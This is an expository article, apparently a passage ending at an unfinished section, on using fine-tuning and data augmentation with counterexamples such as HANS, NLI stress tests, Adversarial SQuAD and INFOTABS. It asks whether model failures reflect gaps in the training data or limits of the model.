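# Fine-tuning on counterexamples to tell gaps in training data from limits of the model

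## Why failure on a challenge set has two explanations

Fine-tuning on counterexamples is a diagnostic test for language models. A researcher takes a model that does well on a standard benchmark but fails on a particular kind of input, trains it a little further on inputs of that kind, and measures what changes. The test dates from 2019. By then, several research groups had found that models with high benchmark scores failed on sentences that people read without much trouble, but it was unclear why. The training data might have held too few examples of the relevant kind, or the model might have been unable to learn what such examples would teach.

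### The task and the training set

Most of the early work concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise. The usual training set is the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including government documents, fiction and telephone calls. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The training portion has 392,702 pairs.

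One pair from the corpus, labeled entailment, has the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" and the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." A reader reaches that label by knowing that to receive something is to get it. But every word of the hypothesis except "got" also appears in the premise, so a program that only counted shared words would reach the same label.

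Some NLI models learn the task from MNLI alone. BERT, which was among the best models on MNLI in 2019, is trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from a very large body of text to fill in masked words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled MNLI pairs, adjusting the weights (the network's numerical parameters) to the new task.

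### Three heuristics, and a test set on which they fail

A heuristic, in this literature, is a decision rule that gives the right label on most training examples but is not valid in general. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models relied on three of them:

- The lexical overlap heuristic: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."
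- The subsequence heuristic: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced."
- The constituent heuristic: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept."

The three heuristics are nested, because a complete clause of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and any such run is made up of words from the premise. A counterexample to a heuristic is an example on which it predicts the wrong label. MNLI contains very few counterexamples to these three.

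To find out whether models followed the rules, McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). A challenge set is a dataset built to include cases on which a suspected heuristic or weakness causes errors. The sentences in HANS come from templates. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" and the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Filling the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran." Each heuristic has five templates on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. That makes thirty subcases with 1,000 examples each, or 30,000 pairs in total.

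HANS is designed to exclude other causes of error. Its nouns and verbs combine plausibly in any order, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis for describing something absurd, such as a book reading a student. Every verb occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each grammatical pattern the templates require. The lexical overlap examples exclude hypotheses that appear word for word as a continuous part of the premise, so errors on these examples can be attributed to the broader overlap rule. Because contradiction and neutral were hard to tell apart in many of these pairs, HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a model that guesses scores 50%.

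McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Only BERT had other training, its usual pretraining. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, SPINN combines phrases along a parse tree, and BERT is a Transformer, a network that relates all input words to one another through attention. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns cover only the HANS examples on which the heuristic gives the wrong label.

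| Model | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Nine of the twelve HANS scores lie below 10%, far worse than guessing. On the other half of HANS, where the heuristics give the right label, the same models scored between 93% and 100%. They answered "entailment" almost every time, as a model following the heuristics would. BERT's accuracy also varied considerably within these averages. It scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor", and 0% when subject and object changed places. Human readers did not show the same gap between labels. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, and the crowdworkers did about equally well on both labels.

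Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) replicated the BERT result in *UNMASK*. Across three runs of fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT averaged about 52% on HANS as a whole, close to what a model scores by always answering "entailment". RoBERTa, which has much the same architecture but more extensive pretraining, reached about 74% after fine-tuning on the same data.

### What the low score leaves open

BERT's 0% on HANS pairs with subject and object exchanged has two possible explanations. One is a data gap, a failure that occurs because the training data did not cover the phenomenon well enough and that training the same model on suitable examples can fix. If so, BERT could have learned how word order affects entailment, but MNLI had almost no examples to learn it from. The other is a model limitation, which means BERT would keep failing however many suitable examples it received. The outputs on HANS would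 be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

McCoy and colleagues wrote that the poor results could come from the architecture, from insufficient signal in MNLI, or from both. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) likewise distinguished "dataset weakness" from "model weakness" and added that the two can occur together. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of NLI evaluation methods, also distinguishes missing training examples from an inherent inability of the model.

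McCoy and colleagues had some indirect evidence that the training data was not the only cause of failure. SPINN did better than ESIM and DA on the subsequence and constituent counterexamples, although all three were trained on the same data. So MNLI must contain some signal against the heuristics, which a model with parse trees can use and the other two did not. However, SPINN's best score was still only 11%.

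Their evidence about BERT points instead to the training data. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same pretrained BERT did well at subject-verb agreement, a task that requires telling the subject of a sentence from its object. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, had destroyed this ability. They concluded that BERT probably had the syntactic information but that MNLI did not make clear how it applies to inference. On the whole, they leaned towards the data as the explanation. That is reasonable, but it relies on an inference from one task to another, and the argument did not yet include a test of BERT fine-tuned on the missing examples.

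RoBERTa's later score shows that a change of pretraining can move accuracy by about 22 points, even with the same MNLI data and nearly the same architecture. A fine-tuned model's behavior therefore depends on what its pretrained weights already contain as well as on the gap in MNLI.

### Three senses of "model limitation"

Part of the difficulty is that "the model cannot do this" may express any of three claims, and they differ greatly in strength.

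The strongest claim is that the architecture cannot represent the rule, so no setting of the weights would produce the right labels and more data would not help. DA, for example, ignores word order. The premises "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" contain exactly the same words, so DA must return the same label when either is paired with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." But only the first premise entails the hypothesis.

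A weaker claim is that this learner does not find the rule from the data given. The learner here is the architecture, its pretrained weights and the training procedure, including incidental details such as the order of the examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much these details can matter. They fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT on MNLI, varying only the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the random batching of the examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, but their scores on the HANS pairs with subject and object exchanged ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

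Those runs all had the same architecture, pretrained weights and training data, so a single run at 0% is poor evidence that any of the three prevents a better result. Even the best run was not far above chance, so the experiment does not show that MNLI is enough to teach the rule properly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that did relatively well on the lexical overlap cases and the runs that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. These basins are regions of weight settings with low training error, separated by a barrier of higher error. MNLI did little to favour one basin over the other, and runs ended up in one or the other by chance.

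A failure of this sort can fairly be called both a data gap and a limitation of the learner, because either better examples or a learner with a stronger built-in preference for syntactic rules might remove it.

The weakest claim we can draw from a failure is that the model's current weights do not apply the rule. This is true of every model that fails, and it implies nothing about what the model could learn. If McCoy and colleagues were right about the syntactic information in BERT, a 0% score on sentences with the subject and object swapped supports only this claim.

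A small amount of further training has different implications for each of the three claims. Suppose that a model trains on a few hundred counterexamples and then labels new ones correctly. Some setting of its weights evidently produces those labels, so the claim that the architecture cannot produce them is false, at least for pairs like the ones in the test. The claim about the original data is still true, because the learner did fail to find the rule in MNLI, and its success with added examples is the reason for calling that failure a data gap. The claim about the weights was true before the extra training and no longer is. If the model does not improve, we can conclude much less, because a short run on few examples may miss a setting that exists.

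### The challenge sets in the first experiments

Liu and colleagues named this kind of further training "inoculation". They fine-tune the model on a small number of examples from the challenge set, then test it on both the original task and the challenge set.

The word "inoculation" has since acquired another use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposed adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model shows less of it once the instruction is removed. For example, a model trained on answers in capitalised Spanish under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answers in English, often still in capitals. The technique is used to control what a model learns, not to diagnose why it fails.

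Liu and colleagues used six challenge sets, none of which was HANS. Five were NLI "stress tests" from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. To build these, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sorted a sample of a strong MNLI model's errors by apparent cause, then wrote programs to produce more cases of the common types.

Three of the tests add a statement that is always true, which leaves the correct label unchanged. The word overlap test appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers the share of its words that also appear in the premise. The negation test appends "and false is not true", because models tend to associate "not" with contradiction. One example pairs the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" with the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true." The length mismatch test appends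 "and true is true" to the premise five times.

The spelling errors test misspells a word of the hypothesis by swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. The numerical reasoning test takes sentences from algebra problems and changes a quantity or puts "more than" or "less than" in front of it.

The model whose errors Naik and colleagues had studied scored 74% on the MNLI development set, but 47% on word overlap, about 40% on negation and 21% on numerical reasoning. Guessing among the three labels gives 33%. These drops may have different causes. Hardly any crowdworker would end a sentence with "and true is true", so unfamiliarity alone might explain the drop on word overlap, whereas the model might be unable to learn to compare quantities.

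The sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembles the question but does not answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true answers, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers' score fell from 93% to 80%, and much of that drop came from mistakes unrelated to the added sentence.

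Jia and Liang concluded that the models could not distinguish a sentence that answers a question from one that only shares words with it. But the models were trained on SQuAD's original paragraphs, which contain no sentences added to imitate the question, so little in their training required them to learn the difference.

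## The fine-tuning test and its three outcomes

The most direct way to test whether a model can learn what its training data left out is to train it on the missing examples. Liu and colleagues did this with models trained on MNLI or SQuAD. They also checked the models' scores on the original task, because a model may lose its ability to do that task as it learns the challenge set.

### The procedure

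1. Split the challenge set into a small training portion and a test portion. Five of the six sets came with a split, and Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 examples at random from each training portion. The numerical reasoning set had no split, so they drew 1,000 of its 7,596 pairs for training and kept the rest for testing.
2. Test the trained model on the original test set and on the challenge test set. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.
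3. Continue training on a small sample from the challenge training portion, with no original examples mixed in.
4. Stop when the score on the original development set has not improved for five epochs. A development set is a held-out set for making decisions during training, and an epoch is one pass through the training sample.
5. Test the new model on both test sets.
6. Return to the model from step 2 and repeat with a larger sample.

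The samples are nested, so moving to a larger size only adds examples. The 100-example sample includes the whole 5-example sample, and the 1,000-example sample includes the whole 100-example sample. Chance still affects which examples are drawn, and any unusual ones in the smallest sample are also in the larger ones.

Liu and colleagues used the original development set in step 4 because a challenge development set would have brought in more challenge examples than the stated number. Using the original set also let them check that the model had not completely forgotten its first task.

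For the NLI sets, they also tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and they halved it during a run whenever the original development score stopped improving. For each sample size, they reported the best challenge score from any rate. This gives the model a good chance to adapt, but it ignores the original score when choosing a rate. They would still pick a rate that gained one point on the challenge set and lost ten on MNLI.

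### Putting numbers on the result

Liu and colleagues reported how much of the performance gap a model closed, but gave no formula. The notation here is added to make the calculation explicit. Let O(k) be accuracy on the original test set after training on k challenge examples, and C(k) accuracy on the challenge test set. O(0) and C(0) are the scores before any such training. Then:

Share of the gap closed = (C(k) − C(0)) / (O(0) − C(0))

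Cost = O(0) − O(k)

Suppose a model scores 80% on the original test set and 50% on the challenge set, a gap of 30 points. After training on 100 challenge examples, it scores 79% on the original set and 74% on the challenge set. The share of the gap closed is (74 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.8, and the score on the original set drops by 1 point.

The denominator always uses the scores from before the extra training. Suppose instead that the invented model ended at 65% on both test sets. The two scores would be equal, but the model would have closed only half of the original gap, and its score on the original test set would have dropped by 15 points. Looking only at the remaining difference would make this result seem better than the first.

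The share can exceed 1 if the challenge set is easier than the original task once the model has been fine-tuned on some of the challenge examples. It is also unreliable when the initial gap is small, since a one-point change is 40% of a 2.5-point gap.

### What each outcome suggests

Liu and colleagues distinguished three outcomes. In one, the gap closes and the original score holds, so the share of the gap closed is near 1 and the drop in the original score is near 0. They concluded from this that the original dataset lacked diversity, which is a data gap, and that the challenge set had not exposed a weakness in the model family. This outcome doesn't show whether the model has learned the phenomenon or only patterns specific to the challenge set.

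In another outcome, neither score changes. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in the model, since it could not adapt even after some exposure to the counterexamples. A short run on a few examples cannot support a conclusion that strong.

In the remaining outcome, the model gets worse at the original task, whether or not its challenge score improves. Liu and colleagues found this outcome the hardest to interpret. They suggested that the challenge examples pull the model towards a distribution that conflicts with the original one, perhaps because the labels occur in different proportions or because one dataset contains accidental cues that the other lacks. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024), a later application of the test, suggests that the same result may reflect overfitting to the added examples.

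Real results can also fall between these cases, and Liu and colleagues said that such results need closer analysis. For example, a model might close half the gap but lose two points on the original test set, and there is no set threshold for deciding which outcome that is.

### Results on the six challenge sets

For the NLI sets, Liu and colleagues tested ESIM and DA, both trained on MNLI. For Adversarial SQuAD, they used two reading comprehension models, BiDAF and QANet.

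| Challenge set | Change in the challenge score | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Gap nearly closed; ESIM closed over 90% with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Negation | Gap nearly closed; ESIM closed over 90% with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Spelling errors | Little change | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | Little change | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | Gap wholly closed, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for DA | Fell substantially |
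| Adversarial SQuAD | BiDAF closed over 60% with 400 examples; QANet was similar | Fell, by 7% for BiDAF |

The two models for each task behaved alike on every set. Liu and colleagues also repeated the NLI experiments with MNLI's second development set, whose genres do not match the training data, and got similar results.

The word overlap and negation results are the clearest. Fine-tuning on 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, removed almost the whole problem. In both sets, a model only has to learn to ignore a fixed phrase. These results make it hard to argue that ESIM could not handle "and true is true".

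ESIM might struggle with spelling errors because it represents each word as a unit and may hardly ever have seen a misspelling such as "ordets" for "orders". Liu and colleagues therefore built a second version of ESIM that also reads each word letter by letter. It adapted no better, and they concluded that the weakness went beyond the way ESIM represents words. Other architectures coped much better without any extra training. Naik and colleagues had found that one model with a character-level component scored 74% on the MNLI development set and 68% with misspellings, while another without one fell from 74% to 51%. The failure to adapt therefore seems to reflect ESIM and DA more than neural NLI models in general.

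Length mismatch gives weaker evidence, at least for ESIM. Before the extra training, the model scored only 2.5 points lower on that challenge set than on the original test set. The gap stayed the same afterwards, but it is too small to be strong evidence of a fundamental weakness.

The numerical reasoning result, by contrast, is surprisingly good. Liu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a model could learn to reason about quantities from as few as 50 examples, so they looked for another explanation in the dataset.

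### Why the original score falls

They found that three rules, applied in order, label most of the numerical reasoning set correctly:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 pairs it covers.
2. If the hypothesis contains one of the phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise the premise contains one of them, so answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

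Together the rules get 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs right, or 82%, without comparing any numbers.

Learning such rules could lower performance on MNLI. Most MNLI pairs don't involve quantities, and a model that applied the first rule to them would answer "contradiction" nearly every time. It would be wrong about two times in three, since only about a third of all pairs are contradictions. Applying the rule to only some of these pairs could have been enough to lower ESIM's score.

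The counts of Liu and colleagues also don't match the recipe that Naik and colleagues published, unless the premise and hypothesis were swapped. In the recipe, the hypothesis of an entailed pair contains "more than" or "less than". For example, the premise that Tim has 350 pounds of cement entails that he has less than 750 pounds. Neutral pairs are entailed pairs with the two sentences exchanged, so the phrase is in the premise. In the counts of Liu and colleagues, however, the phrase is in the hypothesis of every neutral pair.

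If the models trained on the pairs in that order, many of the labels were wrong by the standards of MNLI. For example, having less than 750 pounds of cement does not entail having 350. Learning those labels would lower the MNLI score even for a model that reasoned well about quantities. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether the exchange affected the training or only the analysis, but the possibility that it affected training is a reason not to put too much weight on this result.

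Adversarial SQuAD contains a different accidental cue. The distracting sentence always comes at the end of the paragraph, so a model can avoid it by ignoring the last sentence. Liu and colleagues thought BiDAF probably did this. But in ordinary SQuAD paragraphs the last sentence sometimes contains the answer, so a model that ignores it will get some questions wrong.

Two earlier experiments support this explanation. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on such distractors, but it failed again when they moved the distractor to the front and changed the fake answers. Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, compared where the answer lies in a paragraph before and after a distractor is added. Adding it at the end changes the distribution sharply, because the last sentence then never holds the answer. Inserting it at a random place barely changes the distribution,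 which removes the positional cue.

Skewed labels can have a more extreme effect. Naik and colleagues made another stress test by replacing a word with its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story." Every pair is labeled "contradiction". Liu and colleagues left this set out of their main experiments because a model could master it by always answering "contradiction".

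One model that Naik and colleagues tested scored about 15% on the antonym set and 74% on MNLI. If it learned to answer "contradiction" every time, it would score 100% on antonyms and about 33% on MNLI. The share of the gap closed would be about 1.4 and the MNLI score would fall by about 41 points, but we would learn nothing about whether the model could recognise antonyms.

Fine-tuning on a challenge set can make the model worse at the original task, even if the set has sound labels and no shortcuts. Step 3 uses no original examples, so nothing in the training data corrects an update that causes this decline, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The stopping rule limits the decline by using the original development score, but the weights still change in response to challenge examples alone.

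The SQuAD experiments give some idea of how much this matters. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF from scratch on the original examples together with versions that contained distractors. Its F1 score on ordinary questions fell from 75.8 to 75.1, a much smaller loss than the 7% in the inoculation experiment. Wang and Bansal trained a stronger model on data that included 20% distractor examples, and its score on ordinary questions fell from 84.7 to 83.8. In both cases the distractor was always at the end of the paragraph, but a model that always ignored the last sentence would keep making mistakes on the ordinary paragraphs during training.

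This comparison is inexact because the experiments used very different numbers of examples. Mixing in the original data also does not always preserve performance on the original task. Naik and colleagues added a copy of every MNLI training example with "and false is not true" appended, then retrained two models on the combined data. One stayed at about 70% on the MNLI development set, but the other fell from 74% to 67%.

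### Choosing a model that does well on both tasks

Some of the damage may come from how Liu and colleagues selected their runs. The learning rate that gives the best challenge score may change the weights a lot, while a lower rate would have scored nearly as well and preserved performance on the original task. If so, the damage shows only that the selected run could not do well on both the challenge set and the original task.

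Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, changed the selection rule. For each number of challenge examples, they trained many versions of the model with different learning rates, numbers of training passes and, for BERT, random seeds. They then kept the version with the highest average of the two scores:

(challenge score + original score) / 2

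Richardson and colleagues called this "lossless inoculation". They generated eight challenge sets from formal rules. Six test basic logic, such as negation, conditionals, counting and comparison, and two test what follows when a word in a sentence is replaced by a more general or more specific one. One pair has the premise "John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John" and the neutral hypothesis "Erik is taller than Gordon". They used between 50 and 3,000 training examples from each set.

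The table gives average accuracy in percent after this training, and the average loss on the MNLI development set in points.

| Model | Six logic sets | Two word-substitution sets | Loss on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 86.4 | 96.5 | 5.9 |
| DA | 71.7 | 93.5 | 6.7 |

BERT had averaged about 47% on the logic sets after training on standard NLI data, so it gained about 50 points while losing 1.3 on the original task. Richardson and colleagues stressed that this required a careful search over training settings, and that versions with a lower average score were often prone to catastrophic forgetting. BERT's losses on the original task could therefore be caused by the training procedure, since other settings avoided most of the damage.

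Even with selection, ESIM and DA lost some of their original accuracy, and the size of the loss depended on the topic. All the models could learn word substitution while keeping their original accuracy, but training on comparisons reduced it substantially for the models other than BERT. DA never mastered comparisons, which Richardson and colleagues attributed to its insensitivity to word order.

They also trained models on the challenge sets alone, with no earlier training on standard NLI data. The models mastered nearly every set, but scored below chance on the standard benchmarks. A high challenge score is therefore easy to get when performance on the original task doesn't matter, and it is little evidence that one model can do both.

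Despite its name, the "lossless" method can still produce a large loss on one task, because a large gain on the other can offset it in the average. This happened in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which used the same selection rule. Its models had trained on the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), an older dataset with the same three labels as MNLI. The challenge set tested how "not" reverses an inference. For example, children who are not holding plants are not holding flowers either, but they could be holding plants without holding flowers.

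The table shows the two measures for their results. Accuracy is in percent and cost is in points. The shares are approximate, because the scores from before the extra training appear to cover the whole challenge set and those from after it only the test portion. CBOW and BiLSTM are simple baseline models, and CBOW ignores word order.

| Model | SNLI before | SNLI after | Challenge before | Challenge after | Share closed | Cost |
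|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 | 95.5 | 1.30 | 13.0 |
| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 93.5 | 1.27 | 7.0 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 56.9 | 39.4 | 96.2 | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 90.5 | 2.2 | 90.0 | 0.99 | 0.3 |

ESIM lost 31 points on SNLI, but its average over the two tasks rose from about 64% to 77%, so it counted as an improvement under the selection rule. Richardson and colleagues had mentioned an alternative that would avoid this problem, which is to pick the version with the best challenge score among those whose score on the original task stays close to its best value.

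It is not clear why ESIM lost so much more than BERT. Unfamiliar text is an unlikely cause, because the sentences came from SNLI with a single noun replaced. But the challenge set has only two labels, entailment and neutral, so ESIM and CBOW may have stopped answering "contradiction" after training on it. A model that never gives that answer can score at most about two-thirds on SNLI, and both ended below that. This is a guess, since the published table does not break the scores down by label. BERT trained on the same two labels and kept its SNLI accuracy, perhaps because pretraining let it learn the challenge set with smaller changes to its weights.

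### An example with tables as premises

An experiment on the INFOTABS dataset shows how much the overall drop in performance can leave out. Each premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia, and each hypothesis is a sentence that the table entails, contradicts or leaves open. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tested a large version of RoBERTa trained on this dataset. They suspected that its answers often depended on the wording of the hypothesis, or on facts learned in pretraining, and too little on the table.

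They altered the examples either by editing the hypothesis or by changing the table so that it no longer matched the real world. For example, the table for the album *Breakfast in America* gives its length as 46 minutes, so changing "46 minutes" to "56 minutes" in a hypothesis turns an entailment into a contradiction. In the table, they replaced the album's length with the 125-minute running time of the film *Bridesmaids*. Some alterations flipped the correct label and others preserved it. None of the altered examples had the label "neutral", because neutral cases were harder to alter reliably.

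Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 300 altered examples, nesting the samples as in the original procedure. They tried three learning rates and kept the lowest, because the model did not converge at the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest samples. The last three rows leave out neutral examples.

| Test examples | Before | Edited hypotheses: 100 | Edited hypotheses: 300 | Changed tables: 100 | Changed tables: 300 |
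|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 74.9 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| Test set with misleading wording | 65.6 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 63.9 | 62.2 |
| Test set with new topics | 64.9 | 58.5 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 57.6 |
| Altered, label flipped | 51.5 / 44.0 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| Altered, label preserved | 69.6 / 69.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 74.2 |
| Same examples, unaltered | 68.9 / 72.0 | 68.1 | 68.4 | 66.1 | 65.6 |

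Where the "Before" column has two numbers, the first is for edited hypotheses and the second for changed tables.

The model improved slightly on the flipped examples in both experiments. With 100 edited hypotheses, it closed about 37% of the performance gap between the flipped examples and their unaltered originals, and with 300 changed tables, it closed about 29%. Its performance on all three original test sets got worse. Gupta and colleagues classed both results as damage to the original task and concluded that solving the problem would require better models or better training methods.

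The two experiments seem to have harmed the model in different ways. After training on 100 edited hypotheses, the model lost 7.4 points on the standard test set, but only 0.9 points on the unaltered examples that exclude neutral cases. About a third of INFOTABS test examples are neutral. If the examples in the last row are typical of the other two labels, accuracy on neutral cases must have fallen by roughly 20 points. We would expect this drop from training on data in which "neutral" is never the right answer. Including a few unaltered neutral examples in the sample might have prevented much of it.

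Changed tables also contained no neutral cases, but here the unaltered examples lost 5.9 points and the standard test set 5.2, so missing labels cannot be the main cause. The extra training may instead have discouraged the model from relying on what it remembered from pretraining. INFOTABS tables are true, so remembered facts often lead to the right answer on the original test sets. If the model stopped using them, part of the drop in accuracy would come from losing that heuristic. The experiment did not test this, and ordinary forgetting could have produced the same scores.

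An average can hide a loss of this kind in other fields too. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a case from automated driving in which the smallest amount of extra training reduced one model's tracking error over all frames to 87% of its earlier level, but raised it to 115% on frames where the car was turning. Larger amounts of training reduced the error on turns to 91% and then 79%.

*Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023), a later study of INFOTABS, found that the effect on the original task also depends on the type of alteration. Each RoBERTa model trained on 500 examples of one type. Training on character-level changes improved performance on the original test sets, while training on altered numbers or locations lowered both the original and the challenge scores. Accuracy on negation improved by 25 points, but accuracy on paraphrases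 hardly changed. A single model trained on the types one after another forgot the earlier ones.

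## Adding HANS-like examples to the training set

Inoculation continues training a model that has already learned the original task. In augmentation, the researcher instead mixes counterexamples into the original training set and trains a fresh copy of the model on the combined set. For BERT, this means starting from the pretrained weights, before any fine-tuning on MNLI.

Adding counterexamples to the original training set (augmentation) makes forgetting less of a problem, because the model still trains on the original examples. Success with augmentation shows that the learner can find one set of weights that fits both kinds of data, whereas success with inoculation shows that a trained model can move away from its heuristic. The disadvantage is that researchers often add thousands of counterexamples, and success with thousands does not show that a hundred would have been enough.

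### The same examples used in both ways

A year before the inoculation experiments, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues tried both methods on one model in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018). The model was InferSent, a recurrent network trained on SNLI that turns each sentence into a vector. The challenge set consisted of comparisons, such as the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man" with the hypothesis "The man is more cheerful than the woman". These two sentences contain the same words, so the label depends on word order.

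InferSent scored about 45% on the comparisons and 84.8% on SNLI. Further training on 40,000 comparisons alone raised its comparison score to 99.8% but lowered its SNLI score to 56.4%. Training from scratch on SNLI and the comparisons together gave over 99% on the comparisons and 85.0% on SNLI.

The second result shows that the two tasks do not conflict. The first alone left this unclear, because a conflict could have explained the damage to SNLI. Part of the damage probably came from the labels, because the comparisons include no neutral pairs. Dasgupta and colleagues concluded that InferSent had failed because SNLI rewards shortcuts, and that the model could learn the comparisons. A longer account of the same work, *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019), cautions that augmentation helps only if the model generalises from the examples it receives, because there are infinitely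 many possible sentences.

Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, found a much larger difference between the two methods. Fine-tuning Flan-T5-Base, a small language model, on algebra problems alone reduced its MNLI accuracy from 81.0% to 16.5%. That is half of what guessing would give, so the model had probably stopped producing valid labels for many pairs. When half of the training examples came from MNLI, the model scored 86.2% on MNLI and did as well at algebra as when it was trained on algebra alone. It still scored 83.8% on MNLI with only one MNLI pair for every fifteen algebra problems. Reynolds ran each setting only once, but a difference of almost 70 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

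Training on new examples alone does not always cause forgetting. In *VAULT*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write hypotheses that a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI would mislabel. They mixed these with original examples to prevent forgetting, but training on the new examples alone also raised SNLI accuracy, from 88.5% to 90.5%. The best mixture raised it to 92.6%. The new hypotheses belonged to SNLI premises and covered all three labels, which may be why they did so little harm.

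### Thirty thousand new pairs

To test whether their four models could learn to do well on HANS, McCoy and colleagues retrained each one on the MNLI training set plus HANS-like examples. They generated 1,000 new pairs for each of the thirty HANS subcases, excluding any that appeared in HANS itself. The resulting 30,000 pairs were about 8% the size of the MNLI training set.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns cover the HANS counterexamples after augmentation. Before augmentation, no model had scored above 16% on any of the three groups.

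| Model | MNLI before | MNLI after | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4 | 66.0 | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 77.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SPINN | 67.0 | 63.9 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 84.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models were also at least 92% accurate on the pairs where the heuristics give the right label, so they had not simply switched to answering "non-entailment". DA is the exception, since it ignores word order and cannot separate many of the pairs.

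ESIM's result is the most striking. Trained on MNLI alone, it had scored 1% or 2% on each group of counterexamples. With HANS-like examples added to the training set, the same architecture, still with no pretraining, labelled all three groups correctly. ESIM was therefore able to represent these distinctions, even though it had not learned them from MNLI.

BERT and ESIM improved slightly on MNLI, while DA lost 6.4 points and SPINN lost 3.1. A gain of 0.3 points could easily be chance, because the 100 BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues later compared, all trained on the same data, differed by up to 1.2 points on the MNLI development set. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the losses, because both DA and SPINN saw the MNLI examples throughout training. DA may have suffered because the new pairs taught it to rely less on word overlap, which is a useful cue on MNLI, without giving it a better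 cue it could use. SPINN's loss is harder to explain, since it learned nearly all of the new pairs.

### Was the data or the architecture at fault?

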